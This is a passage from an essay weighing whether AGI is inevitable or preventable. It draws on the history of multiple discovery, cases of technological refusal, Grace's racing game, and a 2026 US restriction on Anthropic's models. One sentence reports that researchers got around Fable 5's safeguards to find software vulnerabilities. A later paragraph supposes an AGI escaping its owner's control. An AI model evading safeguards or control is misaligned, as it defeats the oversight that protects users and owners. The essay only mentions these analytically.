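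The lists can't settle the matter, because nobody can count inventions that were never made. The 37% is therefore an extrapolation from the multiples, and it depends on inventions being made the way apples are picked.

The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined several lists and again found a Poisson pattern, across 1,546 cases according to Kelly. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are interchangeable and the inventions inevitable. Simonton himself concluded that scientific creativity comes mainly from chance combinations, which logic, genius and the spirit of the age can help or limit.

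A determinist can accept Price's model and extend it over several generations. If a new thousand men reach for the apples in each generation, the share that nobody has ever touched falls from 37% after the first generation to 14% after the second and 0.7% after the fifth. Nearly every apple is found eventually, provided that people keep reaching, which is Bostrom's condition again, but the order in which they find them is random. The model therefore supports the view that technology has a predictable endpoint but counts against a fixed order.

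### How often people rediscover ideas

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out that lists of multiples show that independent discovery happens, but not how often. He turned to studies that come closer to counting everything. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, register almost all their results in one database, and about 2.9% of the proteins in one study had more than one independent team working on them. The American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

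If the chance that someone else will publish an idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody will publish it within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. Clancy acknowledges that the yearly chance may not stay constant. He also finds that independent discovery is much more common for ideas that people know will be important. AGI is such an idea, and many well-funded teams are pursuing it, so if one company dropped out, the delay would probably be far shorter than these averages suggest.

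Isolated groups provide a better test because they can't copy one another. After the First World War broke out, citations to papers from the opposing side fell by 85%, and scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians made discoveries that remained unknown in the United States for decades.

Kelly describes the opposite result in nuclear research around the Second World War. Six isolated teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each found the formula for whether a chain reaction will sustain itself, although only two used it in their experiments.

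Both results may have the same explanation, which is that isolated groups converge when they pursue the same definite goal from the same starting point, and drift apart when they choose their own questions. All six nuclear teams knew about the discovery of fission, which German chemists had published in 1939. AI companies also draw on the same published research and have similar goals, so if one of them finds a way to build AGI, others will probably find it soon. But we can't infer from this what people would have built if the twentieth century had gone differently.

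### Societies that took other paths

Barnett and colleagues look for a broader test in societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation and his had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farming, cities laid out on grids, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and professional armies.

The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish is better evidence of robustness than the telephone, but it is selective. It includes the concept of zero, which Spain got from India through Arabic mathematics, and omits iron smelting, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, which the Spanish had and the Aztecs lacked. It also has no bearing on computers. Industrial technology has arisen only in one interconnected world, so nobody can compare two independent histories of it.

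Drago concentrates on inventions that people failed to make, failed to use or lost. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Incas loaded cargo onto llamas' backs instead of using them to pull carts. The Greeks built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared astronomical calculator. Drago dates it to the second century BC and says that nobody built anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. The Romans made extremely durable concrete that engineers only recently learned to recreate.

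A determinist can reply that Mexico had no horses or oxen to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. But Europe had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages, so it is less strange than it seems that Mesoamericans didn't use them. This hardly helps the determinist, because a simple and useful device can evidently go unused for millennia after its parts become available.

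Roman concrete is a weaker example than Drago suggests, because later builders regained most of its capabilities without recovering the recipe. By the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton was making mortar that set under water, and modern steel-reinforced concrete can do things that Roman concrete couldn't.

Determinists usually say that such cases are only delays. The blogger keller, who identifies as a technodeterminist, objects in *Water Above the Ocean* that delays can be very long, just as some water stays in lakes and glaciers high above the sea and some ice has been frozen for over a million years. In keller's view, how an outcome comes about also matters, even if the outcome doesn't change. India and Canada both became independent of Britain, but hundreds of thousands of people died during India's independence, while Canada's was gradual and peaceful.

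Drago calls the appeal to delay unfalsifiable, because determinists can say of any missing invention that it hasn't arrived yet. The carts now in Mexico aren't evidence for determinism, because the Spanish brought them. The Spanish arrival also made it impossible to know whether Mesoamericans would have built carts by themselves.

A testable version of the claim would name the prerequisites in advance and set a deadline. Barnett and colleagues come close when they say that invention follows "quickly" once the prerequisites are in place. If "quickly" means within fifty years, the claim has clear counterexamples. The Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon of 1783 was made of cloth and paper and rose over a straw fire, all of which Europe had had for centuries. Italian craftsmen were making spectacle lenses by about 1300, but the telescope appeared only in 1608.

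People can explain any invention's date by identifying a missing prerequisite afterwards, such as cheaper cloth for balloons or smoother lenses for telescopes. These explanations may be right, but a fair test would take every invention that became possible in some period, including those that nobody made for centuries, and measure how long each one took. That would require a complete list of such inventions, which does not exist.

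These examples are consistent with a more modest claim, that the waits for inventions have become shorter. Kelly reports that the gap between the first and last independent discoverers of the same thing has shrunk over the centuries. Far more people now look for inventions, and they hear about prerequisites almost at once.

### Some form of AI, or this one

Fisher and Severini trace disputes over AGI to rival views of this history. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". The camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will keep accelerating. For example, Kurzweil sees exponential growth, but the physicist Theodore Modis, who supplied much of his data, sees the middle of an S-curve, which eventually levels off.

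Both kinds of curve have produced wrong predictions. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining in 1909 and predicted that the pace of progress would approach infinity by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%, but use in the United States has reached about 92%.

Fisher and Severini say scientific proof can't settle these questions, but evidence does bear on them. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that where good results are hard to define, AI has to learn by copying people and so won't outperform them. Researchers can test this by asking experts to judge human and AI work without knowing which is which. Fisher and Severini also cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. Economists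 can measure whether AI systems can supply that growth.

They are more convincing on the effects of belief. If companies and states think AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it before its rivals do, so the belief makes AGI more likely to be built.

Whether AGI is inevitable depends on how narrowly one describes it, as with the war of 1914. Kelly believes that technology is inevitable, but only at the level of general types of invention. At least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly concludes that the electric light bulb was inevitable but that Edison's version was not. Similarly, *technological inevitability* (2008) gives the Betamax format as an example of a failed technology, but people still got home video recorders even though Betamax lost to its rival.

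The evidence from invention best supports the claim that people will build *some* form of advanced AI if they keep developing technology. Many groups want it, more than one method might work, and work on it would probably continue without any single group or method.

The claim that AI had to take its present form has much less support. Large language models depend on text that people put online over decades. Without the internet, researchers might have relied more on robots that learn by trial and error, or on simulated evolution, and capable AI might have come much later.

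The order of inventions within AI is also partly open. Drago observes that nothing in principle requires tools for cyberattacks to come before tools for defence, just as nobody needs bigger arrows to make bigger shields. The dates are even more open, because they depend on budgets, chip supplies and laws.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that AI agents will replace human workers entirely instead of assisting them, so they need to show what form AI will take as well as that it will be invented. Simultaneous invention can't establish the form. The same laboratories can build systems that replace workers and systems that assist them, and how widely firms use each will depend on cost, demand and regulation.

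## Whether a powerful technology can be refused

The history of invention suggests that somebody will find a way to build advanced AI if enough people keep trying. But people might decide not to try, or governments might stop them. AGI is *unpreventable* only if nobody has the power to refuse it or stop it, and the usual argument for this is rivalry between countries. Suppose a country bans a technology that strengthens armies and makes factories cheaper to run. Its rivals adopt the technology and can then outsell, threaten or conquer the country. It has to copy them or decline, so nearly every surviving country ends up using the technology, whether or not anyone wanted it.

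The political scientist Allan Dafoe described this mechanism in 2015 and called it "military-economic adaptationism". He doesn't claim that it removes all choice. Over ten years in one factory, managers, unions and engineers will argue about how to use the machines. But over centuries and among many states, competition eliminates arrangements that leave people poor or weak. So determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales.

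Competitive pressure to adopt a technology is strong only if a country that abstains has rivals able to exploit this, and if the technology would give them a large advantage before the country could change its mind and catch up. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists many cases of restraint, including Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years. Japan was an island country at peace, with little foreign contact, so the restrictions did it little harm. American warships arrived in 1853, and within about twenty years Japan was training a modern conscript army.

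In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined two centuries of data and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. They attribute this to competition, because leaders fear attack or coercion. Their result supports Dafoe, but it also shows that the pressure varies with politics. Unlike the second law of thermodynamics, this pressure weakens when states form alliances or make agreements they can verify. Milner and Solstad also studied the spread of technologies that mostly already existed abroad, whereas AGI must be built before anyone can copy it.

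### When racing pays

Rivalry also hurts those who abstain only if the technology benefits those who build it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, shows this with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build, and a player who builds gives up one unit. If only one builds, that player takes ten units from the other. Building may also cause a disaster, in which case each player loses ten units and there is nothing to win. The table gives one player's average result.

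| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Build while rival holds back | Both hold back | Both build | Hold back while rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 |

If there is no risk of disaster, the players are in an arms race: each does better by building, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. If disaster is certain, each does better by holding back, again regardless of the other. At a 50% risk, the best choice is to do the same as the rival. With these numbers, building is always the better choice if the risk is below 45% and never the better choice if it is above 90%.

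Grace says that she made the numbers up, and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building an AI. If a disaster means a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, building alone is no longer worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 8%. She reports that the median researcher puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5% to 10%, a range that includes this threshold. But a player who is sure that the rival will build should still build unless the risk exceeds 90%, because a second builder adds no danger in this model. Two countries could therefore both prefer a ban and still race because neither trusts the other to keep to it.

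### Attempts at refusal

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, accept that people can delay or regulate a technology, but deny that people can give one up entirely if it offers "quick, overwhelming" economic or military advantages. They cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which began with textile tools in the 1770s and ended in 1843. Smugglers and emigrants took the designs abroad despite the ban. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

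They also cite encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, announced in 1993, which would have let officials decode private calls. It also spent three years investigating the programmer Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program had spread abroad over the internet. The government dropped the investigation in 1996 and most of the export controls in 2000. In both cases, one person could carry the essential knowledge across a border, in memory or on a disk.

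Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test, because no conventional weapon comes close to matching them. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union followed in 1949, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Yet Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which were abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Many of the countries that gave up had American protection, which was a partial substitute for their own bombs.

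Refusal therefore failed for the world as a whole but succeeded in most countries that considered building the bomb. For AI, success in most countries may not be enough. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) points out that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with how much people built, so two nuclear power stations are about twice as worrying as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case regulation as strict as that of nuclear power would still be inadequate.

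A ban without inspections may not stop a determined state from cheating, as the history of biological weapons shows. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Russian government admitted the programme only in 1992. The cheating did not force the United States to resume its own programme, probably because American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack.

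Several countries have refused nuclear power. Campaigners stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors, and the last one shut in 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that such refusals cost $1 billion to $10 billion and cause 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and dams could supply the same electricity. Korzekwa adds that refusal can reinforce itself. From about 1970, American regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply, and nuclear power stayed expensive.

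Human cloning is harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain. The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that a mammal could be cloned from an adult cell, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. Grace notes that countries with very different cultures have, without any explicit agreement, held back from cloning people and editing human genes. When a Chinese scientist did edit the genes of embryos that became babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, so one generation is too short a test. This is reasonable, but it means cloning is not evidence for either side.

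Grace lists other valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although these bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Maas's list includes an AI programme, a ten-year effort to develop "machines that think" that the US defence research agency DARPA ended in the early 1990s, moving the money to more practical computing. Research on AI continued elsewhere, so this decision at most delayed it.

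### What counts as an overwhelming advantage

Drago objects that nobody can test the rule proposed by Barnett and colleagues, because any technology people develop counts as having had a decisive advantage, and any they refuse counts as having lacked one. The objection is fair unless defenders of the rule judge the advantage before they know the outcome. They could estimate how much a technology would benefit its user, how soon, and whether anything else would do the same job.

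Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, is a good candidate for such a test. By Korzekwa's figures, it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion. A country that received just 5% of the benefit would gain at least $50 billion a year, five times the highest estimate of the cost. Yet no country has deployed it, and opposition from scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments. Norms among scientists can change quickly. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers about it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

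Geoengineering counts against the view that people always seize a large benefit. It counts less against the narrower rule, because the worst harms of warming still lie ahead and no country can keep the benefits for itself. Korzekwa thinks his cases may not show strong resistance to temptation, mainly because it was uncertain who would gain. He expects companies to find it easier to profit from AI.

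Whether a technology has a substitute also depends partly on what people choose to develop. Drago points out that renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported it for years. Specialised AI systems might similarly provide some of what people want from AGI, such as new medicines. Barnett and colleagues may be right that full replacements for workers will outcompete more limited tools in many jobs, but they do not estimate how large the advantage would be or how quickly it would appear.

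If AGI did what its owner wanted, it would probably pass any reasonable test for a large and rapid advantage, so the rule would predict that refusal will be very hard. But an AGI that escaped its owner's control might give the owner no advantage at all. Borretti uses this point against the claim that AI is too valuable not to build, since he expects the economic benefits of superintelligence to go to the machines.

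### Who could stop AI now

Borretti thinks AI can be stopped mainly because so few organisations can advance it. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and says that even a slight advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. The same small group of researchers moves between the leading laboratories. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and then had to raise its offer by about half. Borretti thinks only the United States and China are in the race, whereas even North Korea has built nuclear weapons.

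In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act against one of these companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a few days after their release. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within a day it withdrew both models for everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the order as a blanket ban in practice.

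The ban was short. The government partly eased it on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to general release, but Mythos 5 became available again only to American organisations the government had approved. OpenAI also limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request. In August the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the emerging system "de facto licensing".

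The episode shows that a government can stop a leading AI company from selling a model. It is weaker evidence that a government could prevent AGI, because the order restricted who could use Anthropic's models, not what Anthropic could develop. To prevent AGI, a government would have to restrict training for years and persuade or compel other countries to do the same.

Competition with China makes this harder. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump had earlier delayed an order creating a voluntary reporting system because he didn't want to threaten America's lead. It also warns that cutting off foreign users signals to other countries that they shouldn't rely on American AI. If those countries buy from China instead, restraint will have strengthened a rival, as Dafoe's theory predicts. But American policy has been inconsistent. In Just Security's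 *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the former White House adviser Dean Ball calls it "baffling" that the government cut off even allies while loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China.

Borretti and Grace both think cooperation with China is possible. Borretti argues that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese. Grace adds that if fear of China were all that kept the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down together. Both arguments depend on the two governments believing the danger is great. A government that expects to control superintelligence will see less reason to agree, and one that suspects the other of cheating will want inspections. Inspections could be difficult because, as Korzekwa notes, a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search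 engine.

Falling costs would also make a ban harder to enforce over time. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to train today, and better chips and methods cut the cost of training an equally capable one by two-thirds each year. After five years, it would cost about $4 million. Enforcing a ban would then mean monitoring thousands of organisations instead of the few companies that can train such a system today, unless the ban also limited chips or research into cheaper methods.

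Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cause a related problem because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it was available only as an online service. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published many capable open-weight models. People can adapt these models cheaply, but training a much better one still takes a great deal of computing power.

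Companies and investors have also committed enormous sums to AI and will resist losing them. The projects that Maas found easiest to abandon had long, uncertain schedules and earned nothing along the way, whereas AI earns money at every stage. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a similar comparison with nuclear power, estimating that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

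A few governments could therefore probably delay AGI considerably if they acted together while training still needs rare chips and huge data centres. It is much less certain that they could prevent it permanently, because a ban would have to hold as training became cheaper and governments changed many times.

### "Someone else will build it"

People draw practical conclusions from the belief that AI is inevitable. Borretti describes executives who decide they must build it first, security officials who decide they must beat China, and safety researchers who look for ways to make superintelligence safe but never consider preventing it. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* adds the message that everyone else must learn to use AI or be left behind.

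Many of these conclusions assume that if one person or company abstains, another will do the same work. How much this matters depends on how long the replacement takes. Suppose two companies working separately on AGI each have about a 10% chance of succeeding in any year. The average wait is about five years, or ten if one company stops. With ten companies that each have a 2% chance, the average wait is again about five years, but if one stops, the wait grows by only about seven months.

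If Borretti is right that only two companies are at the frontier, either could delay advanced AI considerably by stopping. The delay would be shorter if its researchers and chips went to the other company, and a single engineer who resigned would usually cause much less delay. Anyone who argues that the company or the engineer would be replaced should estimate these effects. Grace thinks people often skip this step and treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

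Abstaining can also change what kind of AI gets built, because companies differ in the safeguards they use and the customers they accept. A careful company might therefore argue that it should stay in the race. Grace tested this argument with a model where a rival puts all its effort into speed, and half the value of the company's safety work carries over to the rival's system. With one plausible set of numbers, the company's best strategy was to put everything into safety and let the rival win. With other numbers, racing is the better strategy, so the existence of a rival isn't enough to show that a company should race.

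The argument about replacement also arose in June 2026. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic argued in its defence that other available models could already do what the government feared, and that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but outsiders can check such a claim by giving the other models the same tasks.

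A more extreme inference is that effort makes no difference at all. Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument, and Cicero reports it in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to, the doctor can't help, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that some events are fated together. You may be fated to recover *because* you call the doctor, in which case it is false that you would recover anyway.

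Dennett makes the same point when he distinguishes determinism from fatalism, and it applies to AI too. Drago observes that people who argue that an outcome is inevitable rarely behave as if effort were pointless. Karl Marx considered revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet calling for one, and Mechanize ends its essay by advertising for software engineers. If new staff can bring automation sooner, people who decline to join can help delay it, and the same is true of Verdon's movement.

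### Who benefits from the belief

O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in December 2025 that talk of inevitability serves the companies building AI. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan writes, they mean "you can't stop us". Executives who warn that superintelligence is both dangerous and certain can present themselves as the only people fit to manage it, and then ask for more capital and less regulation. Meanwhile, workers under algorithmic management and people under surveillance get less attention.

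Like Fisher and Severini, he thinks the belief helps bring about what it predicts. Investors fund AI because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies that have the money, and governments delay regulation to avoid holding back their own firms. Other kinds of AI research lose staff and funding. Each step makes AGI more likely, and people then take the progress as proof that the prediction was right.

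A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, and many people who expect superintelligence have no stake in building it. MIRI, for example, wants governments to halt its development. O'Sullivan also notes that since the mid-twentieth century, experts have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't invalidate the evidence from what AI systems can now do.

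His account of how the belief becomes self-fulfilling is more persuasive, and it counts against the idea that AGI is unpreventable. If AGI arrives partly because investors and officials believe that it must, then a change in their beliefs could delay it. The length of the delay would depend on how much of the funding depends on that belief. Many customers pay for AI because it already helps them write software or answer letters, and they would keep paying for better models even if nobody thought AGI was inevitable.
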